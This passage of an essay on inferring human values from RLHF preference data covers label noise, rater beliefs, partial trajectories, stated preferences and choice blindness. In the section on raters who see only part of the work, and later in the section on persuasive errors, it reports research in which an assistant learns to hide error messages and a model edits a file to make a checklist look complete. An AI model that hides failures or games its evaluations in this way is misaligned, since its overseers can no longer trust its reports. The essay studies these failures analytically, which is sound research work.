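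Other experiments also suggest that random errors do limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25 per cent of the labels with random ones lowered a benchmark score from 0.843 to 0.804. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels, but the relationship between performance and the amount of data kept the same form. The Bradley–Terry model itself generated that noise, so the assumed rater model was still correct.

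Which pairs had errors mattered more than how many did. When Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, he nearly eliminated the reward margin, and the smaller model reversed its preference on 40 per cent of fresh comparisons. When he swapped the 30 per cent with the largest margins, most of the reward margin remained, and the same model reversed its preference on 23 per cent. This is worrying because *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more about ambiguous prompts, so real errors probably cluster in the close cases.

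Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what the reward model learns. This is surprising because the usual loss penalises a model most heavily for contradicting a label on a clear pair, so wrong labels on clear pairs should strongly distort the learned reward. The result would be worth repeating on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The gain in quality shrank as he swapped more labels and vanished at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on useless labels, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew.

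### Wrong compared with what?

To measure an error in a learned reward, a researcher needs a correct reward to compare it with. In each of these studies, the researchers chose the correct reward themselves.

| Study | Feedback | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Actions | The value of a goal or the position of a landing pad |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated actions | The reward function given to each simulated person |
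| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops | Reward functions based on the colours of squares |
| Freedman and colleagues | Simulated demonstrations | Set values for lava, the goal and each step |
| Wu | Comparisons | The original labels, or a reward model trained on them |

Chan and colleagues say they used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. If they had asked people to report their rewards, they would have had to make assumptions about how those reports were biased, and they couldn't have detected the errors that wrong assumptions caused.

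Wu's standard, which comes from the original labels, is a different kind of substitute for what the raters valued. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of those labels were already wrong. Random errors mostly shrink the margin. But if the original raters liked confident answers, the model trained on their labels would score such answers higher, and the experiment would count this preference as correct. The experiment measures the damage from additional errors, not how far the original labels were from what the raters valued.

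Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on people adopting the reward function they are given, which isn't guaranteed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models instructed to hold particular preferences. Their decisions were easier to predict when the researchers estimated both the preferences and the errors than when they fixed the preferences at the intended values. This might be because the language models didn't fully follow the instructions, the tasks couldn't distinguish the preferences well, or the assumed model of decisions was wrong.

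The bound from Hong and colleagues has the same dependence on a correct reward, because it uses the planner's error at the true reward. Suppose raters pick B over A 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model infers that B is better by 1 point. These two explanations fit the choices equally well:

| | No defaults | A liking for B's confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of B minus A | 1 | −1 |
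| Default towards B | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of picking B | 73% | 73% |
| Error of the Bradley–Terry planner at the true reward | 0 | 0.46 |
| Squared error in the learned difference | 0 | 4 |
| Bound on the squared error | 0 | about 20 |

The last row assumes that the difference in reward lies between −1 and 1, which makes c about 0.045. The theorem holds in both columns. In the first, the planner and the learned reward are both exactly right. In the second, the planner is wrong and the learned reward has the wrong sign, which the bound allows. But the developer can't calculate the bound without knowing which column applies, and can't learn this from the choices because they are identical in both.

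Testing the fitted Bradley–Terry model's predictions doesn't help, because it predicts 73 per cent in both columns. The planner error in the bound measures how far the real choices differ from those the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the true reward, not the fitted one. Excellent predictions from the fitted model therefore don't show that the planner error is small.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that there is always a choice of columns like this, and each column gives its own distance between the true and the assumed planner. "The distance to the true rater model" therefore has a definite value only once someone has decided which planner is true. The uniqueness assumption doesn't settle this, because it limits the fit to one reward only once the true planner is given. Hong and colleagues deliberately set the ambiguity aside and suggest that future work treat it together with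 errors in the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes more generally that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

The bound is still useful because the normative assumption need not be exactly right. If a developer has good reason to think that tone adds at most 0.2 to the log odds for any pair, and that the Bradley–Terry model is otherwise correct, then every learned difference in reward is within 0.2 of the true one. That is probably accurate enough for most purposes. But the developer can't use the raters' choices to justify a limit of 0.2 rather than 2.

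## What does a choice reveal when the rater is misinformed?

A developer who wants to justify a limit of 0.2 could start by asking why raters prefer worse answers. Some raters have sensible values but false beliefs. For example, a rater who picks the wrong answer about a drug dose may want patients to recover but be mistaken about the dose. If the developer knew what the rater believed, the developer could perhaps correct for the false belief and still infer what the rater values.

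A common model of a misinformed rater scores each answer by its average reward, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. Suppose that a correct dose has a reward of 4 and an incorrect one 0, and that exactly one of two answers, A and B, is correct. If the rater is 90 per cent sure that it is B, B scores 3.6 and A scores 0.4, so the log odds of choosing B are 3.2 and the rater picks it 96 per cent of the time. If A is correct, the learned difference in reward has the wrong sign. The Bradley–Terry model still fits the choices perfectly, because the false belief shifts each answer's score by a fixed amount, just as a liking for a confident tone does.

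### Three ways to score a path

Beliefs matter even more when raters compare unfinished work, because they have to guess what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure quickly. Path A takes it one step to the left and path B two steps to the right. Two raters with the same goal for the robot can prefer different paths. A rater who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers B, while one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A.

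In a numerical version of the example, the robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven cells and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the trip ends at the treasure. Path A ends in cell 1 and path B in cell 4. The treasure is three steps from cell 4 under either belief. It is six steps from cell 1 if the row ends there, but only one if the row wraps around.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three rules that a rater might use to score a path. In the formulas, r is the reward for a step and V(s) is the total reward the rater expects from cell s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total the rater expects from taking action a in cell s and then acting as well as possible.

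| Score | Formula | Rater who thinks the row ends | Rater who thinks it wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of r over the steps | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the steps | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of r over the steps, plus V of the last cell | A −7, B −5 | A −2, B −5 |

Christiano and colleagues used partial return, which ignores the rater's beliefs and so predicts that both raters prefer A. Cumulative advantage comes from Knox and colleagues, who stated it as regret, the same quantity with the opposite sign. Regret measures how far each step falls short of the best available step. Bootstrapped return adds the rater's guess about the future to the reward so far. For these two paths, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return differ only by the value of the starting cell. Both paths start in the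 same cell, so the two rules predict the same choices.

Now suppose that the row does not wrap around, but the rater thinks it does. The rater picks A with log odds of 3, or 95 per cent of the time. What a learning system infers from this depends on which rule it assumes:

- If it assumes partial return, it infers that the step to the left is worth 3 more than the two steps to the right together. A robot trained on this reward has a reason to go left.
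- If it assumes cumulative advantage, it infers that going left is the best move. It also knows that the left side is a dead end, and it takes for granted that the rater knows this too. It therefore concludes that there must be a large reward at the left end.
- If it assumes bootstrapped return, it can attribute the choice to a high expected value in cell 1. The cost of a step can stay at 1, and the robot can still head right for the treasure.

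A single choice doesn't establish the last reading, but other comparisons can support it. Suppose the rater compares going directly from cell 2 to cell 1 with going right, back to cell 2 and then left to cell 1. Both paths end in the same cell, so the reward the rater expects afterward is the same and cancels out. The direct path's total is 2 higher whether or not the rater thinks the row wraps around, which shows that each step has a reward of -1.

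Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one thought it could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The learning system recovered nearly the same reward function for both raters from about 15,000 comparisons of short paths, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same cell.

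The partial return assumption can mislead even when the rater's beliefs are correct. In another of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, one action is worth 0 and leads to a state with a value of 1, while a second is worth 0.5 and leads to a state with a value of −1. Counting what follows each action, the rater prefers the first by 1.5. If the data contain this pair often enough, a system that assumes partial return ranks the two actions in the wrong order. They also point to early experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned rewards included rewards that people expected to come later.

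### What the alignment theorem assumes

Marklund and Van Roy justify the bootstrapped return with a theorem that assumes two axioms. The first, reward representation, requires that some reward function for individual steps represents the rater's preferences between complete futures, including gambles over them.

The second axiom, alignment, connects complete futures with the unfinished paths that the rater compares. The rater must have a single belief about how events unfold from any state. They must prefer one path to another exactly when they prefer the complete future formed by extending that path according to this belief. The belief may be wrong, but it must imply the same long-run mix of states from every starting state.

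If both axioms hold, then by the alignment theorem there is a pair of functions (r, V) whose bootstrapped return expresses all the rater's preferences between paths. In any such pair, r also expresses the rater's preferences between complete futures. The rater's beliefs can change r only by adding the same constant to every step, because there is a single long-run average reward. Every other effect of the beliefs goes into V, which the developer can discard.

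The guarantee fails for raters who break the second axiom, even if the model fits their choices. For example, a rater might favour smooth movements on video without caring about them in the finished product. Their choices between paths then don't match their preferences between futures, and r includes their liking for smoothness. A rater who consistently picks the worse path also breaks the axiom.

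A rater who chooses by cumulative advantage and has false beliefs is a more plausible exception. Suppose the robot in cell 1 pushes left against the wall and stays where it is. A rater who uses bootstrapped return sees a wasted step and takes off 1. A rater who uses cumulative advantage judges the decision instead of the outcome. If they think the row wraps around, they consider pushing left the best move and take off nothing. Marklund and Van Roy show that a system that assumes the rater uses bootstrapped return then learns a reward for pushing left, and a robot trained on that reward would keep pushing against the wall. The learned reward would fit the rater's choices perfectly, because a rater who simply liked the robot to push left could make the same choices.

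So the bootstrapped return removes the ambiguity between goals and beliefs about the future if raters form their preferences as the second axiom requires, but the developer can't infer from the raters' choices that they do.

The method also needs comparisons that RLHF for language models rarely collects. Two complete answers to one prompt lead to different end states, so a developer could move any amount of an answer's score from r to V without changing any prediction. The theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that the rater can compare any two paths, including empty ones, which contain only a starting state and are scored by V alone. For chatbots, this would mean asking raters to compare situations in which the conversation has already ended, without considering the answers that led to them.

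### Beliefs about what the system can do

The rater in the grid may be wrong about the world, but raters can also be wrong about the system they are training. Suppose one video shows a car driving quickly along the edge of a cliff and another shows it taking a slower road inland. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes may prefer the inland road, even though both weigh time against safety in the same way.

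In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs change people's choices. They showed one group a video of a simulated car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each participant then judged 15 randomly chosen pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error.

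Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the person who saw the safe drive. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

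This is reasonable evidence that a short video can change preferences, but it does not measure the size of the change precisely, because the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence and the attention checks removed 44 per cent of the sample. It is less certain that the video worked by changing beliefs. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups valued safety differently at the start, but watching a crash might make people care more about safety as well as trust the car less. When GPT-4 rated the participants' written comments, those from the crash group expressed a lower opinion of the car's driving. This supports the view that the video changed beliefs, but does not rule out that it changed how much people valued safety.

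Dandekar and colleagues change the rule of Knox and colleagues to allow for this. In their version, the rater compares each action with how the rater expects the trained system to behave, rather than with the best possible behaviour. Inferring the reward from such choices therefore requires knowing what the rater expects. If a rater picks the inland road because they doubt the car's driving, and the developer concludes that they dislike speed, the developer may train a car that drives well to be too timid.

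It is also unclear what a rater should expect of the agent. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal expectation as the one that leads to the best system after training. They tested this with simulated raters and an agent that sometimes moved at random near cliffs, and found that accurate expectations usually helped but were not always best. When half of the agent's moves were random, raters who expected this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who expected no random moves. When a tenth were random, raters who expected none did better, with an average return of 3.11 against 1.47 for raters who expected the true rate.

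### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who don't see everything the system did. These raters use what they saw to assign a probability to each thing that might have happened, then compare the average rewards under those probabilities. Their choices are otherwise Boltzmann-rational.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and in this version a hidden failure is worth 1 less to the rater than a visible one. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or to have hidden a failure.

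| What happened | True reward | What the log shows | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that leaves errors visible then earns 3.5 on average, and one that suppresses them earns 3. The rater estimates these averages at 3.5 and 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to suppress errors. This would change only if the rater thought that a log without CUDA concealed a failure more than five times out of six. A developer who wanted only the rater's approval would have no objection to the hidden errors.

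Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better to raters because it makes them overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, in which the system gives up some true reward to stop raters underestimating it. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a worse system to one that is truly the best, the preferred system must show at least one of these faults, provided that the data are unlimited and the same events always look the same to the rater.

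Even if the rater model includes the rater's exact beliefs, the reward can remain undetermined. In the example, the developer would specify that the rater takes a log without CUDA to mean "stopped" or "hid a failure" with equal probability. But a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that suppresses errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the choices show only that their average reward is 11. A reward of 11 for each case fits the choices, but so does a reward of 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. A system that adopted the second pair of rewards would suppress errors every time.

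Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the choices cannot rule out any change to the rewards that cancels out in all of the rater's estimates. Sometimes the only such change is adding a constant, and the choices then determine the total reward of every trajectory up to that constant. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. When they gave the learning system the simulated rater's actual beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of the four, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the assistant still hid its errors.

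They also prove that, where knowing the rater's beliefs would be enough to determine the rewards, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred rewards. This resembles the bound that Hong and colleagues proved for planners, and it has the same limitation. A developer has to know from another source that the assumed beliefs are nearly right.

### Modelling what raters believe

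*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of computer commands. The rater attaches a value to each feature and rates the system's output by the features they believe it has. The developer can then work out these values from the ratings and apply them to the features the output really has.

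Suppose a rater scores computer programs and assumes that any readable program works. The rater gives 5 to a readable program and 0 to an unreadable one. This doesn't show whether the rater cares about readability or about working code, because the two always go together in the rater's mind. A developer then shows the rater a readable program with a failed test, and the rater gives it 1. If the rater now believes the program is readable but broken, readability must be worth 1 and working code 4. A readable program that is broken without the rater knowing should therefore get 1, even though the rater gave it 5.

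Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of anything the system could do. This is guaranteed if adding and scaling combinations of features that the rater believes in can produce every combination that really occurs. The failed test made this possible in the example because it gave the rater a reason to separate the two features.

However, the calculation relied on knowing what the rater believed in each case. Suppose the rater cares only about readability, which is worth 5, and found the program with the failed test a fifth as readable as the first. The scores would again be 5 and 1, but working code would be worth nothing. Lang and Forré acknowledge that many belief models can represent the same values and feedback. One of them has a single feature, "goodness", and describes only how good each output is and how good the rater thinks it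 is. The developer can't use this model to infer values, because specifying it requires already knowing what is good.

Lang and Forré therefore make what they call a philosophical assumption, that a useful belief model is easier to know than the rater's values. This is plausible in cases like the CUDA example, where a developer can see which lines of the log the rater read, but less so for a long essay, where the developer would have to know which claims the rater doubted and which they didn't notice. Lang and Forré also show that the belief model needn't be exact. It is enough for the model to be complete and able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

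### Persuasive errors and agreement

The evidence that real raters reward errors is strongest where somebody can check the result without relying on the raters. Lang and Forré recount a case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. The simulation contains the positions of the hand and the ball, which can be used to check whether the raters were right.

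For language models, they cite experiments by Wen and colleagues from 2024. People who had too little time or skill to judge computer programs or answers to questions were misled into thinking the models performed better than they did. An answer key or a set of program tests can expose such mistakes, because neither depends on how convincing an answer sounds. They also cite work by Denison and colleagues, in which a language model made a checklist appear complete by changing a file without the evaluator's knowledge. That evaluator was simulated, so the work shows what a model can learn from feedback when the evaluator misses something, but not how often people would miss it.

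In each of these cases, the standard shows that the rater was wrong about a fact. To conclude that the learned reward is also wrong, we must assume that the rater cared about that fact. This assumption is hardly controversial when a robot is supposed to grasp a ball, but it is less clear when raters favour answers that agree with them.

In the earlier example of two answers about a drug dose, the rater might say in the prompt that they believe dose B is correct, then pick B 96 per cent of the time. One explanation is that the rater values a correct dose at 4 and is 90 per cent sure that B is correct. Another is that the rater doesn't care about the dose but values agreement at 3.2. A medical reference book can show that A is correct, but that is consistent with both explanations. The developer will assume that the rater wanted the correct dose, and almost everyone would agree. If the prompt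 instead asked for comments on the rater's own poem, many people might say that the rater partly wanted encouragement.

A belief model doesn't remove this ambiguity. The developer can use it to treat a preference for agreement as a mistake, but only after deciding that it is one.

### Why choices do not determine both values and beliefs

Economists have the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this economic work alongside inverse reinforcement learning and describe three unknowns: the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. Without further restrictions, behaviour doesn't determine the three together.

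In a problem with two states and two actions, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour consists of two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. Those two numbers would have to determine nine unknowns: four rewards (one for each action in each state), four beliefs about where the actions lead, and a discount factor.

The drug dose shows the same thing without any planning. If the rater believes with probability p that B is correct, and a correct dose is worth v more to them than an incorrect one, then

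log odds of choosing B = v × (2p − 1)

Log odds of 3.2 fit a rater with v = 4 who is 90 per cent sure of B, or one with v = 8 who is 70 per cent sure. They also fit a rater with v = −4 who wants the patient to get the wrong dose and is 90 per cent sure that A is correct. This is close to the reversed pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with beliefs in place of the planner. The formula already assumes that the rater picks the option they expect to be better, so even if the rater is perfectly sensible, we can't determine the sign of v without knowing their beliefs.

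Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens, but to solve for the rewards they also need some restriction on them, such as knowing the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong restriction can produce a model that fits the observed behaviour perfectly but fails to predict what people do when circumstances change.

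Standard RLHF treats a rater's choice as a judgement of what the system really did, an assumption similar to rational expectations. This is reasonable for short answers on familiar subjects, but false by definition when raters are misinformed. An explicit model of the rater's beliefs could replace it, but that model would be another assumption.

One can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues that estimated what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves. The researchers could treat the reward as known, because a server wants to win the game, and they added some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. A developer could do the same for programming tasks by assuming that raters want code that passes its tests and using the raters' choices to infer which faults they overlook. But the choices would no longer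 be evidence that raters want working code, because the developer would have assumed it.

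## Are stated preferences less ambiguous than actions?

Developers who use RLHF ask people what they want, though only one narrow question at a time. A rater who clicks on answer A is in effect saying that A is better, whereas a chess player who moves a bishop isn't saying anything about what he wants. If statements reveal values more directly than actions do, RLHF may need a weaker assumption about rationality than inverse reinforcement learning does.

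### What asking removes

Suppose a pianist is practising a sonata slowly and with wrong notes. A listener can't tell from her playing whether she prefers a slow tempo, can't manage a faster one, or doesn't want to wake the neighbours. Asking her which of two recordings of the sonata is better makes most of these explanations irrelevant.

She doesn't need technique to compare recordings. *Lecture 8* stresses that judging two answers is far easier than producing a good one, for people and for language models. The players who crashed the simulated spacecraft in the study by Hong and colleagues could presumably have told a good landing from a bad one. Asking also removes differences in effort. Her playing reflects both her taste and her energy, because a fast tempo is tiring, but clicking on one recording takes no more effort than clicking on the other. Temptation also matters less, since a smoker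 who keeps buying cigarettes can still say they would rather not smoke.

The developer also knows which two answers the rater saw, unlike the robot in Freedman and colleagues' example, which doesn't know what options the peanut shopper saw. The rater may still overlook something within an answer.

A developer can also tell the rater which criterion to use. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. If someone asks the pianist which recording is closer to the score, she can pick one she doesn't enjoy, and the listener won't mistake her answer for her taste. In his lecture, Lambert leaves open whether raters follow such instructions or their own values.

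Finally, the rater can explain her choice. If she says the left hand is too loud, that rules out the possibility that she disliked the tempo, which her choice alone would not.

Comparisons also have an advantage over other statements. In a reply to one of Armstrong's forum posts, a commenter says that "I value animals" conveys very little, while "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. People can claim to value almost anything when they don't have to say what they would give up for it.

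The near-perfect comparisons in the study by Ghosal and colleagues support only part of this case. The researchers told participants which reward function to use, so the study shows that people can compare options by a given criterion more easily than they can act on it, but not that they report their own values accurately.

### Speaking is also behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to everything a person does, including answering questions. In that case, the planner is the rule that turns the person's values into words. Taking an answer at face value assumes that the person is sincere, knows their own values, and understands the question as the listener does.

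Armstrong works through an example in *Normative assumptions: regret*, a forum post. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy with it. They say "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. Armstrong assigns one reward to the gift and another to the words, treating the words as acts that have no meaning in themselves. If the person is rational, then

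- after the sword, saying "happy" must be at least as rewarding as saying "unhappy";
- after the iPhone, saying "unhappy" must be at least as rewarding as saying "happy".

Neither condition refers to the value of the sword or the iPhone. The person speaks after the gift has arrived, so their words can't change which one they get. They might have wanted the iPhone but enjoy saying "happy" to people who give them swords.

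This is a silly explanation, but the observer needs an assumption to exclude it. If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are true, then the person wanted the sword. Even then, the person may be thoroughly irrational. Armstrong points out that the same words fit someone who wanted the sword, meant to lie about it, and botched the lie.

In one respect, a paid rater's comparison is weaker evidence of preferences than an ordinary purchase. A shopper who chooses tea gets tea, but a rater who clicks on answer A usually doesn't have to use it, and the pay is the same either way. The click therefore depends on the answer's value only if the rater wants to report it honestly.

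There is a good argument that people would want to state their preferences honestly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who tells a machine their preferences, after which the machine tries to maximise that person's payoff. Honesty is then always the person's best choice, since misleading the machine would make it serve them worse. This model fits a user who trains their own assistant, but it fits a contractor less well, because the contractor may want to finish quickly or give whichever answer will pass a quality check.

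Even sincere raters can understand the question differently. "Better" could mean more correct, more useful or more pleasant to read. A rater's preference may also depend on an imagined situation, as when they prefer the shorter answer because they picture an expert reading it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a later proposal by Armstrong that accounts for this by attaching each statement that A is better than B to the mental model the person was using at the time.

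### Can people say which statements to trust?

One could try to identify the unreliable statements and discard them. In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong suggests training an AI system to recognise lies about facts, then using it on statements about values. He argues that people have a model of their own values, so lying about values feels much like lying about facts and produces the same hesitations and grimaces. He acknowledges that this resemblance is a normative assumption. A commenter replied that most people who claim values they obviously lack aren't lying. They sincerely think of themselves as kind or fond of animals and ignore the occasions when they behaved otherwise, so a lie detector wouldn't flag their statements.

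Another problem with labelling the false statements by hand is that the labels are human answers too, as Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017). If people can mislead when they describe their values, they can also mislead when they say which descriptions were honest. Having other people do the labelling only brings in their biases. Armstrong thinks this procedure is somewhat useful, but expects it to fail badly in unusual cases if anyone uses it to define human values.

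People have a good sense of when to trust one another's words. They expect more honesty in a relaxed private conversation than in a courtroom, a political debate, or a thank-you to a formal relative. But nobody has written these exceptions down as a precise rule. The exceptions also make a preference for simple explanations less useful. If a person's words are always true and their actions consistently match them, the simplest explanation may be that the person is rational. If the words are true only in certain contexts, the observer needs a complicated account of those contexts, and simplicity no longer favours the sensible explanation as clearly.

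Armstrong argues in *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018) that statements, actions and feelings of regret roughly agree in everyday life. He compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. A barometer, a thermometer and a wind gauge are interchangeable there, but their readings would conflict in a rainstorm. On this view, asking people works well for familiar questions, such as which recipe is easier to follow, but may work much less well in situations that advanced AI creates, where people's words and actions may diverge and nobody has agreed which to go by.

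In the comments, a critic suggests asking idealised people to work out what human values are, with as much time as they like. Armstrong replies that we can already name ways this might go wrong, such as social pressure within the group, so we can't define human values as whatever the group concludes. The critic responds that the group could foresee these dangers too and guard against them. The disagreement bears on deliberative reward, which is also what someone would say under better conditions, so a developer has to decide which conditions count as better.

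### Asking people what their mistakes are

A developer could ask raters directly which of their own choices were mistakes. If people's answers were stable and agreed with one another, the developer could use them to supply the missing planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to doubt that the answers would meet these conditions.

The Allais paradox is one reason to doubt that stated preferences are less ambiguous than actions. In its standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million and then the chance of $5 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair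 of options is the first pair with the same 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both.

Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational here. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants reversed their earlier judgement. If a developer had asked those participants whether they had made a mistake, the answer could therefore have depended on whether they had heard the argument yet.

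Miller reported in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also have blind spots about their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of a person's values and mistakes partly reflects the culture and personality of whoever gives it, and how the question was presented. The same is true when people describe themselves.

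Some cases are clear. Nearly everyone agrees that hearing a random number shouldn't change what a product is worth to them. But Armstrong's 2017 post varies this example. In one version, the customer offers less money after the seller insults them, or more after a compliment. In another, the seller does this while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the reaction to public insults perfectly rational, with the private insults somewhere in between. The behaviour has the same form in each version, since something other than the product changes the price. We judge the versions differently because of our opinions about which influences ought to matter.

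A commenter on the post applies this to money pumps, a standard demonstration of irrationality. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original item and less money. But a person who enjoyed swapping things might consider the money well spent. To call the payments a mistake, we have to know that people don't value swapping for its own sake, and we can't learn that from their choices.

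### Preferences that depend on the question

The arguments so far assume that people already have values and may fail to report them. But psychologists have found that people partly construct their preferences while answering. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use this as one of their objections to treating human values as a reward function.

The earlier example of social security numbers and prices illustrates this effect, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment published in 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price, say whether they would pay that price for various products, and then name the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product.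 For a cordless keyboard, students with the highest fifth of numbers offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for those with the lowest fifth.

This doesn't show that actions are better evidence than words, because the students knew they might have to buy something at the price they named. It may even be an argument for comparisons. More than 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so the random number changed the amounts but hardly affected the ranking.

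However, the order of questions can reverse an answer. In a 1948 survey reported by Hyman and Sheatsley, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters and allow them to send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36 per cent agreed. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73 per cent agreed. The earlier question may have biased people towards consistency, or it may have reminded them of fairness, which they cared about all along. The percentages fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them which answer showed what people really valued.

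Economists have also compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay. Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of 1.35, so a person who says $13.50 would typically pay about $10. In some studies the ratio was far higher. If people exaggerated every value by the same factor, they would still rank the options correctly, but they may exaggerate more for options that make them look good. For example, a rater may choose a balanced news summary over an entertaining one, but read only the entertaining kind at home.

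Economists usually use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. The term treats the payment as the true value, which is reasonable for predicting sales. But a person who promises $20 to charity and gives $10 might regard the promise as the better guide to their values and the payment as a lapse. Deciding which is the error requires the same kind of normative assumption as inferring values from actions.

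Explanations are unreliable in a similar way. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet they explained their choices by differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position. The Bradley–Terry model would give the rightmost pair a reward almost 1.4 higher than the leftmost. A developer could discover the position effect by rearranging the stockings, but not by reading the explanations.

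### Raters who don't notice a swapped answer

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone changes their recorded choice. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset and wrote a reason for about half of their choices. In four of these cases, the page where they wrote the reason showed only the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

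Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 per cent of the swaps went undetected. In one trial, a participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Earlier experiments found the same effect, called choice blindness, when people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps.

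Wu concludes that the experiment challenges the assumption that raters' preferences reflect stable internal states. The assumption may be wrong, but the swaps are weak evidence against it. A rater can have a real preference for one unfamiliar text over another and still fail to recognise, a few seconds later, which one they preferred. The rater made the choice before the swap, and ordinary RLHF would have recorded it correctly.

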